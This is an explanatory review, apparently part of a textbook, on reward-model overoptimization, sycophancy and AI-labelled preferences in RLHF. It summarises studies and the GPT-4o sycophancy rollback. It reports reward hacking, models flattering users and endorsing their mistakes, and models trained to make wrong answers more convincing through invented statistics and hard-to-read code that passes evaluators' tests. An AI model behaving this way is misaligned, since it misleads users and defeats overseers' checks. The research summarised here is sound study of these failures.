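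The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, and few people would agree. The experiment can't count this as an error because it treats the gold model as right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work, which covers the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

### Where the curves peak

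The gold score, averaged over many prompts, rose and then fell in a regular way. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let the gold reward R be zero at the start. Gao and colleagues found that

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ for each method and each proxy. Roughly, α describes how quickly optimisation produces gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

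For best-of-n sampling, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

Halving β therefore doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the start. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's distance from the start.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β × e^(α/β − 1)

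The gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. The ratio α/β is in an exponent, so the peak is much more sensitive to β than in best-of-n sampling. The table uses invented constants to show the shapes of the two curves.

| Distance d | Best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 1.31 |
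| 2.7 | 0.87 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 7.4 | −6.3 | 0 |

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so a peak at d = 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. Generating more than that would make the chosen response worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they ran the experiment with n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. They chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

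The formulas also can't be used to compare the two methods fairly at the same distance, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. This is partly because some of that movement doesn't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same proxy score, the curves looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

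### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy got larger, while β fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came further out. The trend was regular enough to predict how well a proxy of a given size would do.

More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

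A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This suggests that larger policies don't exploit a reward model more, but two sizes are weak evidence.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. But at any given distance, it raised the policy's proxy score without improving its gold score. The penalty made training settle earlier along the same gold-score curve, much as stopping the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO's clipping also holds the policy back, and they couldn't explain why it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

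### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence from the initial policy, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

√( min(log M, K) )

If the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses is on average about σ√(2 log n) better than the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so even a perfect learner can't use them to find anything better than the best of 2M. A policy that stays within a divergence of K also can't gain more than σ√(2K), so the most it can gain is the lower of the two limits.

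The practical advice is to let the KL divergence, K, grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by about 2.3. A smaller increase wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to distinguish at that size, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held, a bit less tightly, when the team added noise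 that reversed a third of the labels.

If the formula is right, returns to more data diminish very quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Doubling √(log M) from its value at 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

The formula gives the height of the peak but not the fall after it, so it complements Gao and colleagues' curves. Neither study used human labels. Aouad and colleagues chose from a fixed pool of responses, or reweighted the pool to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty, instead of training a policy.

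### Keeping the reward model accurate during training

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar responses is to ask people about them. Developers pause training, collect comparisons of what the policy now writes, and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues recommend this, citing 2022 work by Yuntao Bai and others at Anthropic. Their formula also gives a rough idea of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

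R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With the constants from the table, a single run to d = 4 gives 1.23, while four rounds of d = 1 give 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. This calculation assumes that distances add up and that every new reward model works as well as the first. It must fail at some point, because it implies that splitting the same distance into ever shorter rounds would raise the total without limit. Shorter rounds don't reduce the losses from random error, which are part of α.

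In human evaluations, fresh comparisons improved Ziegler and colleagues' summaries but not their story continuations. A likely explanation is that a policy trained to sound cheerful soon produces text that the reward model already scores accurately, whereas summaries can go wrong in more ways.

Reward-model ensembles need no new labels. Developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting points or their data, and they distrust a score on which the models disagree. Suppose three models give one response 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, and another 2.5, 1.0 and 0.4. Both average 1.3, but under a cautious rule that uses the lowest score, the first gets 1.2 and the second only 0.4. Models tend to disagree most about unfamiliar responses, so the rule discourages the policy from producing them. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. One, by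 Jacob Eisenstein and others, found that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. It can persist because models trained on the same preferences can share a bias and so agree on the wrong score.

A newer remedy changes the route that training takes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that similar responses should be about equally good. If a tiny change in a response makes its score jump, the reward model is probably wrong there. They therefore replace the KL penalty with one that steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the score:

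maximise: average reward − γ × ‖gradient‖²

The gradient is large where the average reward changes steeply with the policy's weights. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. In one set of experiments, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still a small fraction of the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

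The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers.

| Training, Ackermann and colleagues | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| RL with no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| RL with KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
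| RL with gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Gradient regularization did best at every size, by a wider margin when the reward model was weak. Training with the KL penalty also beat training without it, even though every run could stop at its best point. That result fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as a form of early stopping, and suggests their warning about settings was justified.

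The language model GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the table shows how well each method matched that model's preferences, not people's. The mathematical argument also assumes a policy that chooses from a continuous range of actions, which isn't true of text. Ackermann and colleagues add that the method might favour a broad, flat region where the score is wrong. A bias that most labellers share could well produce such a region, because if they reward flattery in every form, there is no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

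### Length, with and without a reward model

Dropping the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods. They had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference model, the share of their summaries that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell. When the constraint on this movement was loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

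Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in d, the shape they had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the curves rise and then fall than it is for either equation.

DPO has no separate score for the policy to exploit, but it gets no feedback on responses outside its data. It can also amplify whatever simple feature separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

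Length is the most obvious feature that models might exploit. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO kept making answers longer after their win rate had stopped rising. In their own tests, the implicit rewards of smaller models followed response length more closely. Models that had to stay close to the reference model also relied more on length, possibly because a model with little room to change uses the easiest cue available. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the reference model, but it didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse, so models evidently exploit other features too.

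Gao and colleagues had seen InstructGPT's training method produce very long answers in other experiments, even where a short answer would have been better. A reward model can learn to overrate length in at least two ways. Labellers may have preferred longer answers because they contained more information, and the reward model then favours length even when it adds none. In that case, labellers shown two padded answers would choose the shorter one, and training the reward model on these new comparisons would fix the problem. But if labellers are simply impressed by length, they would choose the longer answer again, and developers would have to change the labelling instructions or correct for length themselves.

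### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, although they could name the right poet if asked. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These are old models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but it still matters whether human preferences caused the sycophancy.

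Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the labeller's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest influences, though not always the strongest. Labellers also rewarded truthfulness.

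No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify even a small effect like this. Suppose agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score difference of log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With a KL penalty weighted at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11.

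The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive response that endorsed the user's misconception with one that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually strong, since each was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also favoured the explained corrections overall, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

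Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the assistant gave more biased feedback and repeated more of the users' mistakes. But with best-of-n sampling from an earlier model, the responses repeated fewer mistakes and were less influenced by users' beliefs about an answer. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed.

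Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, go further in questioning the link to labellers. They point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. They had a language model grade how far each response validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved that validation. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one.

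| Dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for validation concerned claims that deserved it. A troubling exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own prompts. These voters clearly favoured responses that supported a bad moral or interpersonal claim, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data to include enough cases in which the better response disagrees with the user. They haven't tested whether either change makes a trained policy less sycophantic.

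Sharma and colleagues tested a simple remedy. Before each conversation that the reward model scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Responses chosen with this version were less sycophantic, but it still fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred truthful responses. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the responses chosen by the ideal judge were sycophantic, presumably because none of the candidates was truthful. The figure was about 75% for the reward model without the added exchange.

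### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a company's reward went wrong.

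OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a candid answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.3 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.2 and 0.9.

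| Weight on main signal and ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, but training now favours flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic version. It did well in automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of their measures, and the same feedback had gone into the reward, so the new version was likely to do well in the trial. Ziegler and colleagues' evaluations had the same weakness.

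The account is limited as evidence because OpenAI published it a week after the release and called it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI didn't report the effect of removing the ratings alone. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That seems sensible, since a person may enjoy praise for a bad plan and regret it later. The later account promised tests for sycophancy before each release and allowed OpenAI's staff to block a release over a model's behaviour even when users' ratings are good.

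### Wrong answers that convince people

People can at least spot flattery if they look for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training can also make false answers harder to detect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers, so they could compare the answers people approved with the correct ones.

The first task was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at a normal reading speed they could read only about a fifth of it. The second task was to write a program. Ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

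Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on Chatbot Arena's votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who had written roughly two simple tests per problem in a pilot study. In each case the evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

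| Reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows a change in how persuasive the errors were.

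Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the model was trained. The students also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a few careless people don't explain the results.

The models' wrong answers were different after training. Before, an argument might defend one option and end up supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a false answer because of statistics the model had made up. The models' programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests. Faulty programs often passed all the tests the students wrote.

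Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, not reinforcement learning itself. But it doesn't prove that the labellers' mistakes were the source. The people whose judgements of arguments trained the reward model had no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes. Some of the damage may have come from the reward model overrating answers for the same reasons that people in a hurry do.

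The effect is also hard to detect from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, to detect almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed code was doing so. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the programs in Wen and colleagues' study.

### Helping raters check claims

Collecting new comparisons would not have solved this problem, because the same evaluators would have approved the same false answers. The evaluators needed help checking the answers, and the simplest help is more time and access to sources. An annotator who can look up a statistic is more likely to reject an invented one. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers had no internet access because the experiment was meant to show how well non-experts judge unaided. Sharma and colleagues also suggest combining several people's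 judgements, which helps if they make different mistakes but not if the same argument fools all of them.

Language models can also assist the rater. A model can split a long task into parts that are easier to check, write test cases for a program, or point out possible errors in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers while a person judges. Wen and colleagues review work on all four methods. They note that most such studies have not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors, although William Saunders and others did so with written critiques in 2022. An assistant that helps people find ordinary mistakes may not help them find mistakes in answers that training has made convincing.

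The form of the judgement might matter too. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an answer was correct. They suggest testing whether evaluators would be harder to fool if they gave more detailed feedback, for example by marking each claim in an argument separately. Evaluators would then have to judge an invented statistic on its own.

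## AI preferences in place of human ones

In the narrow sense, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only the step of RLHF in which human raters decide which response in each pair is better, replacing them with a language model, the AI labeller. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a broader sense, which covers any use of a model to produce data about the quality of a response. Human and AI labels are easier to compare under the narrow sense, because the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

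### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human preferences, often avoided sensitive topics with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The team wanted an assistant that would refuse such requests but explain why. They replaced the human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles, called a constitution, and kept the human labels for helpfulness.

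The procedure starts with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app. The model then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Next it receives an instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and this time it advises against hacking. The model critiques and revises each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time.

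Bai and colleagues did this for about 183,000 requests, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers from all four rounds. To keep the model useful, they included the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still less harmful than the original answers. Critiques improved the revisions of small models and made no noticeable difference for large ones. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow, although an inaccurate critique does not reliably explain why an answer changed.

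In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful request. A separate labeller, usually a model with only pretraining, reads the conversation and compares the responses using one of 16 principles. Under one principle, it chooses the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The labeller's 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness train a single reward model. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model to score higher on this reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

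### Reading a preference from two probabilities

After the words "The answer is:", the labeller gives some probability to "A" and some to "B" as the next token. Dividing each by their sum turns them into a preference, without the labeller having to write out a verdict. Language models can favour a response because of its position, so in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked for each preference twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results. (They labelled the responses "1" and "2", but the calculation is the same.) Here is an invented example for the moon-landing prompt.

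| Order | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Preference for the rocket answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket answer is A | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.54/0.60 = 0.90 |
| Rocket answer is B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.33/0.60 = 0.55 |
| Average | | | 0.725 |

A labeller that always gave 90% to the first response would produce preferences of 0.90 and 0.10, which average to 0.5, or no preference.

The reward model can learn from the average directly. With p as the preference for the first response and Δ as the difference between the two scores, the loss is

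loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ))

This loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p. For p = 0.725, the best score difference is log(0.725/0.275), or about 0.97. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these "soft" labels than by rounding each preference to 0 or 1. Rounding would have trained the reward model to keep pushing the scores apart.

The team also tried having the labeller reason in writing before it answered. The labeller usually named its choice in the reasoning, which left its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The trained policies then gave more extreme responses, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A probability of 99% corresponds to a score difference of 4.6, while 60% corresponds to only 0.41.

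### What changed besides the labeller

Crowdworkers judged the largest Constitutional AI policy, with 52 billion parameters, less harmful than a policy of the same size trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The Constitutional AI policy was also almost never evasive.

The comparison between human and AI labels wasn't fair, because the standard for judging answers had changed too. When Anthropic collected its human labels, it just asked workers about harm. In the new tests, it told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over an evasive one. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that training on the older labels probably made the human-feedback policy evasive. The result is therefore stronger evidence that written principles are easy to change than that a model labels harm more accurately than people.

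The new policies could also overoptimize. With too much training, they responded harshly to harmful requests or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. Rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading samples.

### The same data with human and AI labels

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and AI preferences more directly. They had a large version of PaLM 2 relabel the pairs in existing human preference data for summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy from the smallest PaLM 2. Human evaluators compared the results with each other and with the supervised model from which training began.

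| Comparison in Lee and colleagues | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels was statistically significant. Both methods made summaries longer, and correcting for length reduced the summary win rates to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately and judged 64% of the supervised model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

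The team estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI estimate used GPT-4's 2023 prices and covered reading each pair twice, with a short written rationale each time. The human estimate used the rates of Google's labelling service. Neither estimate included the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI labelling.

The policies trained with human labels also depended partly on AI judgement. For every policy, the team chose which saved version to test partly by asking a language model which one gave better answers. This doesn't undermine the comparison much, since the team did this for both kinds of policy.

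Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. Instead, the labeller scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one. With a labeller the same size as the policy, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the usual method 60% of the time. One likely reason is that the labeller judges the policy's new responses directly, while the reward model has learned only from old ones. But running the labeller throughout training takes a lot of computation.

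### Models that label their own responses

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the policy itself as the labeller. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A language model generated the scoring examples, and the team kept only those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as humans had.

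The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt. It scored each answer out of 5 three times, and the team averaged the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair, and the team used DPO to train the model on these pairs. The updated model produced and scored the answers for the next round. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

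| Model in Yuan and colleagues | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model's answers and its scoring both improved over two rounds of self-rewarding, although it got no further examples of scoring. But its scoring had improved more when it was trained on examples that the team had filtered using human rankings. Those examples raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, while self-rewarding added only three percentage points.

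The gains in the answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-4 chose the winning answers, and the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues say may have influenced the result. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found that later versions did better. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes mathematics as a weakness of the method, and has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of the whole answer.

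### Human, AI and mixed labels since 2025

More recent comparisons don't show a clear winner. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on many public datasets and tested each model on seven benchmarks, one of which measures how well a reward model predicts votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Training data in *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Who labelled it | Predicting human votes | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
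| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | people | 69.4 | 61.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000 votes | people | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| HelpSteer | people | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 64.4 | 68.8 |

Arena votes were best for predicting other Arena votes, but UltraFeedback did better on average. It also predicted human votes better than HelpSteer did, although HelpSteer has human labels. The table suggests that the choice of labeller matters less than people might assume, but it isn't evidence that AI labels are better, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and size.

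The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures, and human feedback where values or subtle context matter. This advice doesn't fit the experiments very well. Bai and colleagues did almost the reverse by using AI labels for harmlessness, and in Lee and colleagues' tests, AI labels had the clearest advantage in harmless dialogue.

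Developers can also combine human and AI labels, but simply pooling them may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries. A policy trained with it beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They suggest that a much larger share of AI labels, which are cheap, might work better.

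*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI labeller as biased whenever its probability of preferring one response to another differs from that of people. By this definition, a labeller that prefers a response 90% of the time is biased if people prefer it 60% of the time, even though both usually prefer the same response.

A small set of human labels can reveal this kind of bias. Suppose an AI labeller prefers the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs, but on a random sample of 1,000 pairs, people prefer it 10 percentage points less often than the AI does. Subtracting 10 points from the AI figure gives an estimate of 60% for people. The standard error of this estimate is about 1 point if people and the AI disagree on only 10% of the sample, and about 1.4 points if they disagree on 20%. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points,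 so the AI labels hardly help in the second case.

People can also supply critiques instead of extra labels. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000 preference pairs to train a reward model that writes critiques. Only 12,000 of the pairs come with guidance based on human critiques.

### Does agreement justify replacing people?

The argument for replacing human labels with AI ones usually has three premises:

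1. AI labels agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.
2. Agreement with people is the right test of a label.
3. The errors that remain do no more harm in training than human errors do.

If all three are true, developers lose nothing by using the cheaper labels.

There is decent evidence that AI labels agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at least on some tasks. Lee and colleagues' best AI labeller matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while earlier work had found 73–77% agreement between people. But the 78% covers only pairs on which the human labeller was confident, which are probably easier to judge. The best results were 69% for helpful dialogue and 72% for harmless dialogue.

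Agreement between AI and human labels also depends heavily on how developers ask the model for labels. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people on 60% of harmlessness comparisons when it chose between two responses. When it scored each response separately, it agreed on 82%. Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect when they tried two five-point scales with a single model. It agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with one scale and 26.6% with the other. A claim that "AI labels match human ones" therefore applies to a particular model, task and prompt.

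Agreement with human labels is a good test of an AI labeller only if those labels are good. If people pick the better response 84% of the time, a perfect labeller would agree with them on 84% of pairs, while one that copied all their mistakes would agree on 100%. Anthropic's older labels favoured evasive answers, so a labeller that matched them perfectly would have favoured evasive answers too.

An AI labeller's agreement with people doesn't predict the quality of the trained policy very well either. Lee and colleagues' smallest labeller matched people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time. The largest labeller's policy won 71% of the time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet when the team improved the large labeller's prompt, agreement rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred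 the new policy to the one trained with the original prompt 59% of the time. Training a policy and having people judge it is a more direct test, although people can also approve convincing mistakes.

The weakest premise is that AI errors do no more harm than human ones, because the harm depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose an AI labeller chooses the worse response in 20% of pairs, always because it contains a comforting stock phrase. The reward model then learns to reward the phrase, and the policy adds it to every answer. A labeller that made the same number of mistakes at random would be equally accurate but do much less damage.

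A single AI labeller seems more likely to make systematic errors than a group of people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. In a small check reported in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), two psychotherapists reviewed 200 AI labels for responses to therapy clients. One agreed with 184 of the labels and the other with 170, an average of 88.5%, while the therapists agreed with each other 87% of the time. These results seem to strongly support using AI labels.

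But the same figures show how often both therapists rejected the same label. One disagreed with 16 labels and the other with 30. If there were no ties, the therapists disagreed with each other on 26 pairs, and exactly one of them rejected the label on each of those pairs. Both therefore rejected the same label in (16 + 30 − 26)/2, or 10, cases. If they had rejected labels independently, the expected number would be between two and three. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the AI labeller's errors were real mistakes that experts could recognise, even though it agreed with the therapists slightly more often, on average, than they agreed with each other.

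Human errors also follow patterns, such as favouring long answers or ones that agree with the user. AI labels make it more practical for developers to keep labelling the policy's newest responses during training. Bai and colleagues point out that this could be fully automatic, though it wouldn't correct a mistake that the labeller makes every time.

Lee and colleagues found equal win rates for policies trained on AI and human preferences, which is the best evidence that AI labellers' errors need not do more harm in practice than human ones. But their experiments used one family of models, small policies and limited training. Over a longer run, a policy would have more opportunity to exploit any error that the labeller makes consistently.

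### When the labeller is a related model

Patterned errors are a particular concern when the labeller and the policy share pretraining data or one is a copy of the other. If both have learned the same wrong date for an event, the policy will write it and the labeller won't mark it as an error. A labeller that shares the policy's biases may also rate a biased answer as neutral. Lee and colleagues plausibly warn that training could amplify biases passed on in this way, though they didn't measure the effect. They recommend relying on trained human experts in areas such as medicine, law and employment.

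*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the policy's own probability for it. If each round produces the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference model and β = 1, the round squares the probability of every response and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
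|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
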